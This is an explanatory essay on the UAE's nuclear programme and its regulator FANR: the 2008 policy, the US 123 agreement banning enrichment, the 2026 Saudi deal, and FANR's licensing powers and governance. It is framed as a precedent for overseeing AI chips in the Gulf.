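# How the UAE built a nuclear regulator for the Barakah power plant, and what this suggests for overseeing AI chips in the Gulf

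## The UAE's nuclear programme and the job of a nuclear regulator

The Barakah nuclear power plant, on the Gulf coast of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the first commercial nuclear power station in the Arab world. Its four South Korean reactors have a combined capacity of 5,600 megawatts. When the UAE published its nuclear policy in April 2008, it had no reactor, no nuclear industry and no agency able to judge whether a reactor was safe. It created that agency, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), by law in September 2009. Three months later, a Korean-led group won the contract to build the plant. The fourth reactor entered commercial operation in September 2024.

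Gulf states now want to host large numbers of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. US companies design most of these chips, and the United States controls their export because it fears they will reach users it doesn't want to have them. The UAE's reactors come up in debates about overseeing the chips because they also involved a state that wanted a sensitive foreign technology and had no industry of its own to supply it. The UAE got the reactors by accepting limits and building a new regulator from scratch.

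### Why an oil state wanted reactors

The case for reactors rested on a forecast of fast-growing electricity demand. The government expected peak demand to rise from 15,546 megawatts to 40,858 megawatts by 2020, according to Gulf News' *Nuclear energy best viable option to meet future demands says UAE*. That is growth of roughly 9 percent a year. Natural gas could cover only half of the 2020 demand, World Nuclear News reported in *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand* (2008).

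Why not burn some of the oil? The government considered it. Nawah's *United Arab Emirates Peaceful Nuclear Energy Policy*, a summary by the company that now runs the plant, goes through the alternatives. Burning crude or diesel was feasible but expensive and very dirty. Coal might have been cheaper, but the government thought it environmentally unacceptable and worried about the security of supply. Renewables could provide 6 to 7 percent of the required generating capacity by 2020. (That last estimate dates from 2008, before solar panels became cheap, and a good deal of the argument hung on it.)

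The gas shortfall was about 20 of the 40 gigawatts, and Barakah's 5.6 gigawatts would fill a little over a quarter of it. The plant's share of the electricity generated would be larger than its share of peak capacity, because reactors run day and night while the peak lasts a few hours. The planners hoped it would provide up to a quarter of the country's electricity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, later sent a team of foreign regulators to examine the UAE's arrangements. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), described the demand analysis as firm, but the team's task was to compare the UAE's rules with IAEA standards, which did not require rerunning the forecast. The team also praised the consultation behind the policy. MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear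 white paper* (2008) lists the governments the UAE consulted: France, the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Several of these countries were possible suppliers, so the UAE was in effect asking them what they would require of a buyer.

The resulting policy made six commitments. The UAE promised operational transparency and high standards of non-proliferation, safety and security. It would work directly with the IAEA, form partnerships with "responsible nations" and plan for the long term. It also gave up enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to weapons material.

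### The actors and who answers to whom

FANR is a federal body. The Cabinet appoints its board for three-year terms, and the board appoints the director general, who runs the authority day to day. Each year the chairman reports to the Minister of Presidential Affairs, whose ministry has no direct responsibility for energy policy, as the IAEA team noted.

The regulator oversees a company owned by Abu Dhabi, ENEC, which was founded as the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and is now the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company. Its founding law set a term of 99 years and a share capital of 370 million dirhams (about 100 million dollars), and gave it the job of developing, owning and operating reactors. ENEC hired a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to design and build the plant, supply its fuel and help run it. Nawah, a joint subsidiary of ENEC and KEPCO, operates the reactors.

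So KEPCO answers to ENEC under a contract, and ENEC and Nawah answer to FANR for whatever they do under a licence. Nawah's *Regulatory Bodies* also lists the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi as a regulator of the programme.

The IAEA is outside this chain and cannot order FANR to grant or refuse a licence. It has two separate roles in the UAE. It advises on safety, sending review teams when a government invites them. It also has the right to carry out inspections to check that nuclear material is used peacefully, under a safeguards agreement that dates from 2003, years before the UAE ordered a reactor.

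FANR is a federal regulator, while ENEC, the plant's owner, belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, but the same man established both. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan issued the law that created FANR in his role as President of the UAE, and founded ENEC as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. According to the UAE Government's *1st National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010), Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority incubated both bodies before either legally existed. This was a practical way to start, since hardly anyone in the country worked on nuclear power in 2008, but it meant that FANR would have to show it was independent of a company that had begun in the same office.

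### What a nuclear regulator does

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the UAE joined in July 2009, requires each member to have rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement. Most of a regulator's work falls under one of these.

In August 2010 FANR was preparing both regulations, which bind the company, and regulatory guides, which each describe one method that FANR will accept. The UAE Government listed fourteen regulations under development at that date, on subjects including site selection, export controls and the transport of radioactive material. FANR's first finished regulation limited radiation doses for plant workers and the public. Gulf News reported in *Nuclear body establishes safety rules* that it also required the operator to set its own working ceiling, well below the legal limit.

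The regulator has most of its leverage in licensing. Under the UAE's law, a company needs separate approvals from FANR to select a site, prepare it, build on it, commission the plant, operate it and decommission it. At each stage the applicant has to supply the evidence. For a construction licence, the central document is a safety analysis report, in which the company sets out the design and argues that it will withstand equipment failures, human error and natural hazards. The regulator's staff then look for flaws in the report. Staged licensing gives them several chances to stop a project, but it is harder to refuse an operating licence, which would leave a finished reactor idle, than to reject a site, when the company would lose only some survey work.

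FANR began licensing before it had finished writing its rules. On 28 February 2010, five months after the law creating FANR took effect, it granted ENEC a licence to select a site. Its siting regulation was still listed as under development that August.

Inspectors check that the plant matches its licence by watching work and tests, reading records and questioning staff. They see only a sample, so by law an inspection does not relieve the operator of its own duty to check. This reflects the principle, common to nuclear regulation everywhere, that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety, even for work its contractors do. A regulator that designed fixes for the operator would end up having to inspect its own designs.

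When inspectors find a breach, FANR can demand a correction, issue a written warning, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the licence. The law requires the measure to be proportionate to the offence. Suspending or withdrawing the licence would shut down a plant meant to supply a quarter of the country's electricity. A regulator would probably do this rarely, and get most of its results from the lighter measures and the threat of suspension or withdrawal.

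### Safety, security and safeguards

FANR received responsibility for three fields that sound alike in English. What separates them is the source of the danger.

*Safety* concerns accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a pump fails or a tired operator misreads a gauge. The UAE Government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) defines nuclear safety as keeping proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from unnecessary radiation risks.

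*Security* means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving nuclear material, other radioactive material or the facilities that hold them. Security measures include guards, fences and protection against hackers.

*Safeguards* concern the state. They are the IAEA's checks that a country has not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. (Readers who look up the official English translation of the law will find them under the name "guarantees".)

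Safety, security and safeguards address different concerns about a spent fuel assembly, a bundle of used fuel rods kept in a pool of water at Barakah. Safety requires the water to keep the assembly cool and shield staff from radiation. Security means preventing anyone from stealing the assembly or wrecking the pool. Safeguards involve checking that the assembly is still there and is recorded correctly in the national accounts of nuclear material.

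Safety and security measures can conflict. For example, safety engineers want doors that people can get through quickly in an emergency, while security officers want them to stay locked. Because FANR regulates both fields, it can settle such a conflict itself instead of leaving the operator with two contradictory orders.

Under safeguards, FANR keeps the national accounts of nuclear material and checks the operator's records, so it acts as an inspector of ENEC and Nawah. But it is also part of the state whose compliance the IAEA is checking. However honest FANR may be, its own assurance cannot establish that the UAE is keeping its safeguards commitments, so foreign inspectors must also count the material.

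### Radiation control before 2009

The UAE had some experience with radiation protection before its nuclear power programme, because hospitals and industrial firms had used radioactive sources for years. According to the UAE Government's *First National Report on Compliance with the Obligations of the Joint Convention* (2011), the country had 11 medical facilities for nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. They produced small amounts of radioactive waste, which they stored on site or discharged. Some licence holders also had old sources they had never returned to the manufacturer.

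*Federal Law No. 1 of 2002 regulating the use of radiation sources* (2002) governed all this. According to its abstract in FAOLEX, the law's 19 articles set up a directorate to control radiation sources and a committee to adopt rules and emergency plans. They also required a licence to import, store or use sources, and set penalties for offenders.

In June 2006 the radiation department of the Ministry of Energy invited the IAEA to review the system. The reviewers found that the law gave a comprehensive basis for regulation but had three faults. It named five regulatory bodies without clearly defining their roles, it did not cover the government's own uses of radiation, and it left the job of the radiation protection committee unclear. The first fault is the most likely to hurt someone. When five bodies share a task without clear boundaries, a hospital may face two sets of demands, or a radiation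 source may go uninspected because each body assumes another is responsible for it.

The 2009 law dealt with this by merging the five regulators into FANR. The IAEA team that came in December 2011 was convinced that this was an improvement, but it had two worries. The first was that a new authority with four large reactors to oversee might neglect the hospitals, so the team told FANR to balance the two. The second was that the law did not say who should recover and store "orphan" sources, meaning radioactive sources that someone has lost, abandoned or stolen, and that no licence covers. The team asked the government to set up an interim organisation to do this.

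FANR still does routine work. In 2025 it issued about 1,770 licences to medical and other facilities and more than 1,600 import and export permits for radiation sources, and it carried out 227 inspections of places that use these sources, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad.

### From the 2008 policy to four reactors in operation

Accounts of the programme give different founding dates for FANR, each with some basis. The UAE Government's *Federal Decretal Law on Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2009) records that the President issued the law on 10 September 2009, the official gazette printed it on 23 September, and it took effect the next day. The state news agency announced it only on 4 October, according to MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009).

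| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The UAE publishes its nuclear policy |
| April 2009 | The UAE signs the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access |
| 24 September 2009 | The Nuclear Law (Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009) takes effect and creates FANR |
| 17 December 2009 | A nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States takes effect |
| 20 December 2009 | Abu Dhabi issues the law that establishes ENEC (the IAEA gives 23 December) |
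| 27 December 2009 | ENEC announces that it has chosen the KEPCO group |
| 28 February 2010 | FANR licenses ENEC to select a site |
| 8 July 2010 | FANR licenses site preparation and limited construction work |
| 27 December 2010 | ENEC applies for a construction licence |
| December 2011 | Thirteen foreign regulators review FANR for the IAEA |
| July 2012 | Construction of unit 1 begins |
| April 2013 | Construction of unit 2 begins |
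| September 2014 | Construction of unit 3 begins |
| March 2015 | ENEC applies for licences to operate units 1 and 2 |
| July 2015 | Construction of unit 4 begins |
| March 2020 | ENEC announces that unit 1 has its fuel |
| August 2020 | Unit 1 starts to generate electricity |
| April 2021 | Unit 1 enters commercial operation |
| March 2022 | Unit 2 enters commercial operation |
| February 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial operation |
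| September 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation |

The UAE originally planned to connect the first unit to the grid in 2017 and complete all four by 2020. The first unit began generating three years late, partly because the operator's staff were not ready to run it, and the last entered commercial service about four years late. The early steps went much faster. The UAE went from publishing its nuclear policy to signing a builder in twenty months, and its regulator existed in law for only the last three of those months.

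## Renouncing enrichment to obtain reactors and fuel

For most of that time, the UAE had no regulator to show reactor sellers, so it relied on promises in negotiations. Suppliers cared most about its promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and can do the rest with the same technology. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by removing the other atoms. It has to remove about 860 of them to make reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235, another 105 or so to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent, which is weapons grade. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 too, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.) The Arms Control Association (2026), a US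 group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, points out that a government can also hide centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a small or buried site. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and any country that runs reactors has spent fuel.

### The policy of April 2008

The government drew up its nuclear policy over six months, MEED reported, and the Cabinet endorsed it in March 2008, a month before publication. Its title referred only to the "evaluation and potential development" of nuclear energy, which was accurate because the UAE had not yet decided to build a plant. The government used the policy to tell suppliers how the country would behave if it built one.

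ENEC's *The UAE Nuclear Energy Policy* lists six principles, none of which mentions enrichment. US officials who assessed the policy in 2009 counted seven commitments and listed renouncing enrichment as a separate one. Their assessment is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), which also contains the text of the US-UAE agreement and officials' letters about it. The American count is more useful because it isolates a commitment that can be judged by whether an enrichment plant exists, while people can argue for years about whether a government has shown "complete operational transparency".

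Instead of enriching uranium itself, the UAE wanted long-term fuel contracts with foreign governments and companies. It hoped these might include fuel leasing, in which the seller supplies the fuel and later takes it back. Leasing would have solved the problem of spent fuel, which the renunciation made worse because a country that cannot reprocess its spent fuel must either store it or find someone abroad who will take it.

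The policy contained other promises that suppliers could check. The UAE said it would sign the Additional Protocol, join the international conventions on nuclear safety, waste and liability, and follow the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell nuclear technology. It also promised an independent regulator. That promise had practical value in Washington, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and fuel. Dale Klein, the commission's chairman, told President Barack Obama in March 2009 that the UAE was still at an early stage in building its legal and regulatory system. He added that the commission would have to be satisfied on every licensing criterion before allowing an export.

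### From a statement to an obligation

On 21 April 2008 the UAE's foreign minister and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, signed a memorandum in Bahrain on nuclear cooperation, as the UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates-US Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation in Peaceful Uses* (2008) records. In it the UAE repeated its pledge on enrichment and reprocessing. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made similar pledges in preliminary arrangements with the United States that year, according to Arms Control Today (2009), but the UAE's next steps differed from theirs.

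The UAE and the United States had to negotiate a 123 agreement, which US law requires before significant nuclear exports. The agreement mattered even though South Korea would build the plant, because the Korean reactor design is based on an American one and uses some American parts. Two senior members of Congress, Howard Berman and Richard Lugar, thought an early draft did too little to stop the UAE from enriching uranium. The version signed on 15 January 2009 let the United States cancel the agreement if the UAE broke its pledge not to enrich, according to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*.

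Five days later Obama took office, and the two governments reopened the text. Hillary Clinton and Steven Chu, the secretaries of state and energy, told him that the main purpose of the change was to add an explicit ban. The January version would have let the UAE enrich uranium if it accepted the consequences, whereas the version signed on 21 May made enrichment a breach of an obligation to the United States.

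Congress then had 90 days of continuous session to object. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009), the review period ended on 17 October, the UAE cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and the agreement entered into force on 17 December. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Law had banned enrichment and reprocessing inside the country.

The pledge became harder to undo as it moved from policy to law to international agreement. A cabinet can revise its own policy, and the UAE can change its Nuclear Law, which the President issued by decree, without foreign consent. Amending the 123 agreement, however, requires American consent.

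### What the agreement forbids and permits

Article 7 of the agreement bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" within its territory and from carrying out activities there for, or relating to, enrichment or reprocessing. The definition of a sensitive facility also covers plants that make fuel containing plutonium and plants that produce heavy water, which some reactors need and which suits reactors that make plutonium.

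The ban applies to everything in the country, whoever supplied it. Article 6 covers only material with an American connection, which nobody may enrich or reprocess unless both governments agree. Under Article 6 alone, the UAE could have bought centrifuges and uranium elsewhere and enriched the uranium without American permission.

Article 7 does not ban all fuel-cycle activity, however. It applies only inside the UAE's territory, so on its wording the UAE could buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad. It also does not stop the UAE from mining uranium or making fuel assemblies from imported enriched uranium. In its 2008 policy, the UAE made a wider promise to take no part in the fuel cycle beyond managing its waste, but that promise has only the force of a policy.

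If the UAE seriously violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium produced with it. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. It must also consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE a reasonable time to correct it.

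Nobody is likely to ship a reactor component back to the United States after it has spent ten years in radioactive service. The threat to end cooperation is more credible than a demand for returns, because reactors, unlike AI chips, need fresh fuel every year or two. They also need spare parts and technical help. But ENEC can buy from other countries, so a US cut-off would hurt most if other suppliers joined it.

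The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039. Article 7 would still bar the UAE from enriching after that for as long as covered American material or equipment remains in the country, unless both governments agree that the items no longer have any nuclear use that matters for safeguards. In "exceptional circumstances of concern", the United States can also require the UAE to send spent fuel or plutonium covered by the agreement abroad, without first showing a breach. US negotiators took this provision from a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

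### The Additional Protocol as a condition of supply

The minute attached to the agreement, which is equally binding, required the UAE to bring the Additional Protocol into force and give up its Small Quantities Protocol before the United States would license any export. The Small Quantities Protocol suspends most detailed safeguards rules for states with almost no nuclear material, so giving it up meant that the UAE would face the full rules before it had much to report.

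Witnesses in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331* said the United States had never before made the Additional Protocol a condition of this kind. The condition added little for the UAE, which had already promised in its policy to adopt the protocol. In February 2009 the UAE asked the IAEA's board to approve the text, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement*. The board did so in March, and the UAE signed in April. American exports still had to wait until the protocol was in force, so the UAE could not obtain them by signing and then delaying.

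The protocol and the ban on enrichment strengthen each other. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium if it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. Inspectors who find a centrifuge hall must then work out its purpose, which the owner will probably say is peaceful. In the UAE, the purpose would not matter, because any enrichment plant would break the agreement. The protocol also gives inspectors wider access, which makes them more likely to find such a plant.

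### What the UAE received

In return for the UAE's flat prohibition on enrichment, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. When the two governments decide how much nuclear fuel the UAE may hold, they must take account of the limits it has accepted on making its own, which gives it an argument for keeping a larger reserve. The United States also promised not to withhold its consent on these matters for commercial advantage.

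The UAE got better terms on spent fuel. At its request, the United States agreed in advance to let the UAE send spent fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing, if those countries were willing. Plutonium recovered there cannot return to the UAE without further US agreement. US officials accepted the argument that giving up reprocessing leaves a country with fewer ways to handle its waste. They also liked the idea of moving spent fuel out of the Middle East.

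The UAE was also protected against a neighbour getting a better deal. In the minute, the United States confirmed that its terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If that ceases to be true, the UAE can ask for full details of the better terms, and then for consultations about amending its own agreement to restore equality. Egypt had obtained a similar clause in 1981.

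### Why the UAE accepted

The UAE needed to earn suppliers' trust. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya, had moved goods through Dubai. Stein (2009), in *US UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, listed lax export controls, ties with Iran and human rights among Washington's remaining concerns. The UAE had passed an export control law in 2007, but passing it did not prove that officials would enforce it. Giving up enrichment altogether offered suppliers an assurance that did not depend on the UAE's record of controlling goods shipped through the country. Stein judged that Congress was unlikely to vote against the agreement, and Congress let the review period run out.

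The concession also saved time. The UAE had an agreement in force twenty months after the memorandum in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated for more than a decade, and the Arms Control Association reports that earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia refused to adopt the Additional Protocol or to give up enrichment and reprocessing. By 2026 the UAE had four reactors running, while Saudi Arabia was still considering bids for its first two. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia approved its atomic energy plan only in 2017 and may have been in less of a hurry. But the delay in its negotiations with the United States came largely from the two conditions the UAE had accepted.

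The UAE probably lost very little commercially by renouncing enrichment. It had no fuel industry, and US officials found virtually no nuclear science base in the country. An enrichment plant is expensive to build and makes economic sense when it serves many reactors, but the UAE was planning only a handful. Even the United States, with far more reactors, has very limited civil enrichment capacity and has relied on imports. A country that still worries about a fuel cut-off can store fuel or buy from several suppliers, and both are cheaper than building an enrichment plant.

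If the UAE never wanted to enrich, it gave up something it did not value, which makes the renunciation weaker evidence of good intentions. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear programmes in the Middle East, told DW that the UAE had wanted reactors mainly for the prestige of being the first Arab country to have them, and much less for any military purpose. If so, suppliers learned little from the promise about what the UAE wanted in 2009. The promise was still useful to them, because a later ruler who wanted centrifuges would have to break an agreement with the United States and put Barakah's fuel supply at risk.

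### Unequal rights

The main objection in principle to asking a buyer to give up enrichment is that it adds a condition to a bargain the supplier and buyer have already made in the NPT. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Many of them read that right as including enrichment.

Under Article 12 of the agreement, nothing in it affects either country's inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the renunciation is described elsewhere as the UAE's "voluntary decision". So in legal terms the UAE kept its right but promised not to enrich. That answers the formal objection, since states limit their own freedom in almost every treaty they sign. It is harder to say whether the choice was voluntary in a fuller sense, because the United States asked for the promise and also controlled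 technology the UAE wanted. The UAE did make the pledge in its own policy before the agreement existed, though by then it had consulted the United States and seven other governments.

US treatment of Japan and South Korea strengthens the complaint. The United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel. The US agreement with South Korea provided a way for it to enrich uranium to below 20 percent, and in November 2025 President Donald Trump dropped the long-standing US opposition to its doing so. South Korea, which built Barakah, may therefore end up enriching uranium while the UAE is barred from it.

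Iranian officials use such differences to criticize the United States. *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026) quotes Ali Zeinivand, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry, as saying, "America has a history of discrimination." Iran has an obvious interest in saying this, and its history of concealed nuclear work is a good reason to treat it differently from South Korea. But a restriction is hard to present as a general rule when suppliers apply it to only some of their friends, and each government that accepts it makes it easier to press the next one to accept it too. That gives countries a reason to refuse even if they have no plan to enrich.

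### Did it become a standard?

Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region. Supporters began to call its terms the "gold standard", meaning a permanent ban on enrichment and reprocessing and, often, adherence to the Additional Protocol. Taiwan later accepted a similar ban in its renewed agreement with the United States. Otherwise the standard did not spread far, and later US administrations moved away from insisting on it.

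The first test in the Gulf came in 2015, when Iran reached an agreement with the United States and other powers that allowed it some enrichment. Members of Congress asked whether the UAE wanted to be released from its own ban. Frank Klotz, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, told a House subcommittee that he knew of no request from the UAE to lift it, according to Dawn. The equal-terms clause would have been of little use to the UAE in any case, because it compares agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the Iran deal was not one.

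The US-Saudi agreement is one. The two governments declared in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations, and their energy ministers signed the text in July 2026. The Arms Control Association reviewed the documents that the Trump administration sent to Congress on 24 August. Its account and the UAE text give the following comparison:

| | UAE agreement (2009) | Saudi agreement (signed 2026) |
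|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Forbidden | Possible if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study; up to 5 percent at first, and up to 20 percent after a further study |
| Additional Protocol | Must be in force before any US export | Not a condition; the IAEA makes extra checks only at sites covered by the cooperation |
| US enrichment technology | Excluded | The governments will consult about transfers after the study |

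The agreement also differs on reprocessing. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that it would allow Saudi Arabia to reprocess nuclear waste. Some important terms are in two confidential side letters. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free to pursue it after ten years, on its own or with another country. If that is right, the study may delay Saudi enrichment but not prevent it.

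Saudi Arabia got terms that the UAE did not, partly because it held out for longer and had long said that it could turn to Russia or China, which have different non-proliferation conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts that either would have supplied enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for the Additional Protocol or a comparable safeguards arrangement before such a sale, and neither has provided the technology to Saudi Arabia so far. Another reason was that the Trump administration wanted reactor orders for American companies. The Saudi case suggests that the UAE's terms depended on the two sides' bargaining positions in 2009, and that a buyer willing to wait could do better.

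Support for the gold standard in Congress has also softened. In November 2025, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the standard applied to Saudi Arabia. The following July he said the Saudi deal stood to benefit both countries. WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* reports, however, that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, demanded the same safeguards as in the UAE deal.

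The agreement's future was still unsettled at the start of December 2026. Trump had announced in July that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and others recognised Israel. In the same post he wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", according to Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*. But the text he sent to Congress contains no condition about Israel and provides a path to enrichment. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicted that the agreement would take effect that month, but said the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still make it difficult to carry out.

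### The UAE's option to reopen its own agreement

Once the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE will have a strong case that its neighbour has better terms. Article 7 of the UAE agreement bans enrichment outright, and by the Arms Control Association's account Saudi Arabia accepted no comparable ban. American officials could reply that Saudi Arabia has received only a study and still needs US consent to enrich, but the UAE agreement also has a consent rule, in Article 6, in addition to the ban.

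Public talk of using the clause has come mainly from outside the UAE government. The Arms Control Association warned that the UAE could renegotiate, and *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), a column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, raised the possibility that other countries with 123 agreements have the right to do so. Eid described the clause to DW as a right to renegotiate, but it only lets the UAE require the United States to show it the better terms and discuss an amendment, which the United States can refuse to make.

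The UAE also has reasons not to ask to enrich uranium. It already has its reactors, the economic case for making its own fuel is still poor, and a request would revive the doubts that the renunciation was meant to settle. It might do better to use its claim to equal treatment to bargain for something else it wants from Washington. To enrich, it would need both American consent and a repeal of the ban in its own Nuclear Law.

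## Writing the 2009 law and making the regulator independent

The ban on enrichment takes up one sentence of the Nuclear Law. Most of the law's 72 articles set up FANR and define the duties of the companies it regulates. The energy minister proposed the law and the Cabinet approved it, so the government that wanted the reactors also wrote the rules for regulating them.

Before finishing the law, the government sent a draft to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States to help ensure that it was consistent with the IAEA's Fundamental Safety Principles, on which the agency bases its detailed standards. According to the IAEA team that examined FANR in 2011, the government took their comments into account in the final version. All four countries had companies that sold reactors, and South Korea's later built Barakah. A seller might prefer a lenient regulator, but weak regulation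 would also have been bad for business, because an accident at Barakah would damage the builder's reputation.

### Licences, inspections and penalties

The UAE government's *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* gives FANR the sole power to license nuclear and radiation work (Article 6). Only FANR can amend, suspend or revoke a licence, and it must give reasons if it refuses one. FANR's power extends to the free zones, where companies work under separate business rules. Unlike the 2002 radiation law, the new law covers the state, because its definition of a "person" includes public bodies. This coverage is essential for Barakah because ENEC is state-owned.

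Article 25 lists fourteen activities that need a licence, from choosing a site to disposing of waste. FANR's board can add others by regulation, without going back to the Cabinet. But a FANR licence does not replace permits from other authorities. By late 2011, FANR had signed or was negotiating 16 memoranda of understanding with bodies whose work was related to its own.

Article 5 lets FANR enter a site at any time to inspect it, and Article 35 provides for unannounced inspections. Inspectors often need documents too. To judge whether a pump would keep running in an earthquake, for example, an inspector needs the manufacturer's test results, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret. Article 29 therefore requires the operator to hand over whatever information FANR considers necessary, including suppliers' proprietary data. This duty falls on the operator, not the supplier, so ENEC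 needed contracts with KEPCO that gave it access to this data. Article 9 gives suppliers some protection by letting FANR keep trade secrets out of what it publishes.

When inspectors find a breach, Article 37 requires the operator to correct it, investigate the cause and prevent it from happening again. If violations are serious or safety has deteriorated, FANR must order the operator to cut back its activities. If the operator misses a deadline for correcting a safety or security breach, Article 36 requires FANR to do the work itself, or hire someone to do it, and bill the operator. FANR's estimate of the cost is final. This power is probably more useful for dealing with a leaking radiation source in a warehouse than for repairing a reactor.

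Under the 2009 law, operating a nuclear facility without a licence carries up to a year in prison, a fine of 1 million to 10 million dirhams (about $270,000 to $2.7 million), or both. Article 62 sets a higher maximum fine, 50 million dirhams, for carrying out any regulated activity without a licence, even though operating a nuclear facility is one of those activities and sounds like the more serious offence. Even 50 million dirhams is small next to the cost of a reactor, and the threat of prison probably matters more to the people who run one. Article 62 also applies to anyone who deliberately gives FANR false information for a licensing decision or destroys documents it has required.

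FANR must publish its licences, the reasons for its licensing decisions, summaries of what its inspectors find, and any penalties it imposes. This duty has a broad exception, since FANR may withhold any document it considers confidential. By March 2015 it had issued 21 regulations and its safety evaluations for the construction of all four reactors, according to the law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE preparing for the era of Nuclear Power Supply* (2015).

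### The board and the director general

FANR's board makes every decision to grant, refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. The director general reviews applications and recommends a decision, but has no vote. Article 10 of the law reserves board seats for qualified UAE nationals, but the law sets no nationality requirement for the director general. In 2009 the UAE could therefore hire an American, William Travers, to run the regulator and still leave final licensing decisions to Emiratis. Travers had been executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

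The board may not have known enough to disagree with the director general. The Cabinet named a chairman, Ahmed Al Mazroui, and eight other officials "from across various policy disciplines", according to the business news site Zawya (2009). With so few nuclear specialists in the country, the board must have relied heavily on its foreign staff. By 2011 FANR was setting up an international group to advise the board on complex technical and policy questions, but the director general was to be the liaison, so even this advice would reach the board through him.

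The law protects board members from some kinds of pressure by barring them from taking part in any regulated activity, directly or indirectly, and from having a personal interest that conflicts with FANR's. Government officials said in 2009 that the ban on business ties also covered members' families, according to The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*. Article 10 of the law does not mention families, though a relative's contract might well count as a conflicting interest.

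The Cabinet can replace a member mid-term only on grounds that the law lists, such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction or misconduct. One of the grounds is any conduct that "contravenes the interests of the Authority", which gives the Cabinet wide discretion. Terms last only three years, so a Cabinet unhappy with a member can also wait and then appoint someone else. Current and former members may not take a public position on anything that has come before the board unless the board agrees, so the public would probably never hear of a disagreement over a licence.

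The law's English translations differ, which makes it hard to say exactly how the law divides authority. The Arabic text is binding. The table compares the translation in a United Nations Environment Programme database with the one on the UAE Government's legislation portal.

| | UN database | Government portal |
|---|---|---|
| FANR's aim (Article 4) | To "regulate and develop" the nuclear sector | To "regulate" the nuclear sector |
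| Annual report (Article 11) | The chairman submits one to the Minister of Presidential Affairs | No mention |
| Grounds for replacing the director general (Article 16) | Include "requirements of public interest" | No such ground |

The first difference matters because a regulator that must also develop an industry has a reason to regulate it leniently. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs until Congress split it up in the 1970s. On the second, the IAEA team in 2011 described the annual report to the minister as a requirement. The third affects the director general's job security, since a government can describe almost any dismissal as in the public interest.

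### Budget and fees

FANR plans its budget three years at a time. The government sets general objectives, FANR works out what it must do to meet them and what that will cost, and the director general submits a budget to the board. The finance department then reviews it in some detail before approving it. An independent auditor examines the accounts, and FANR sends them to the Cabinet.

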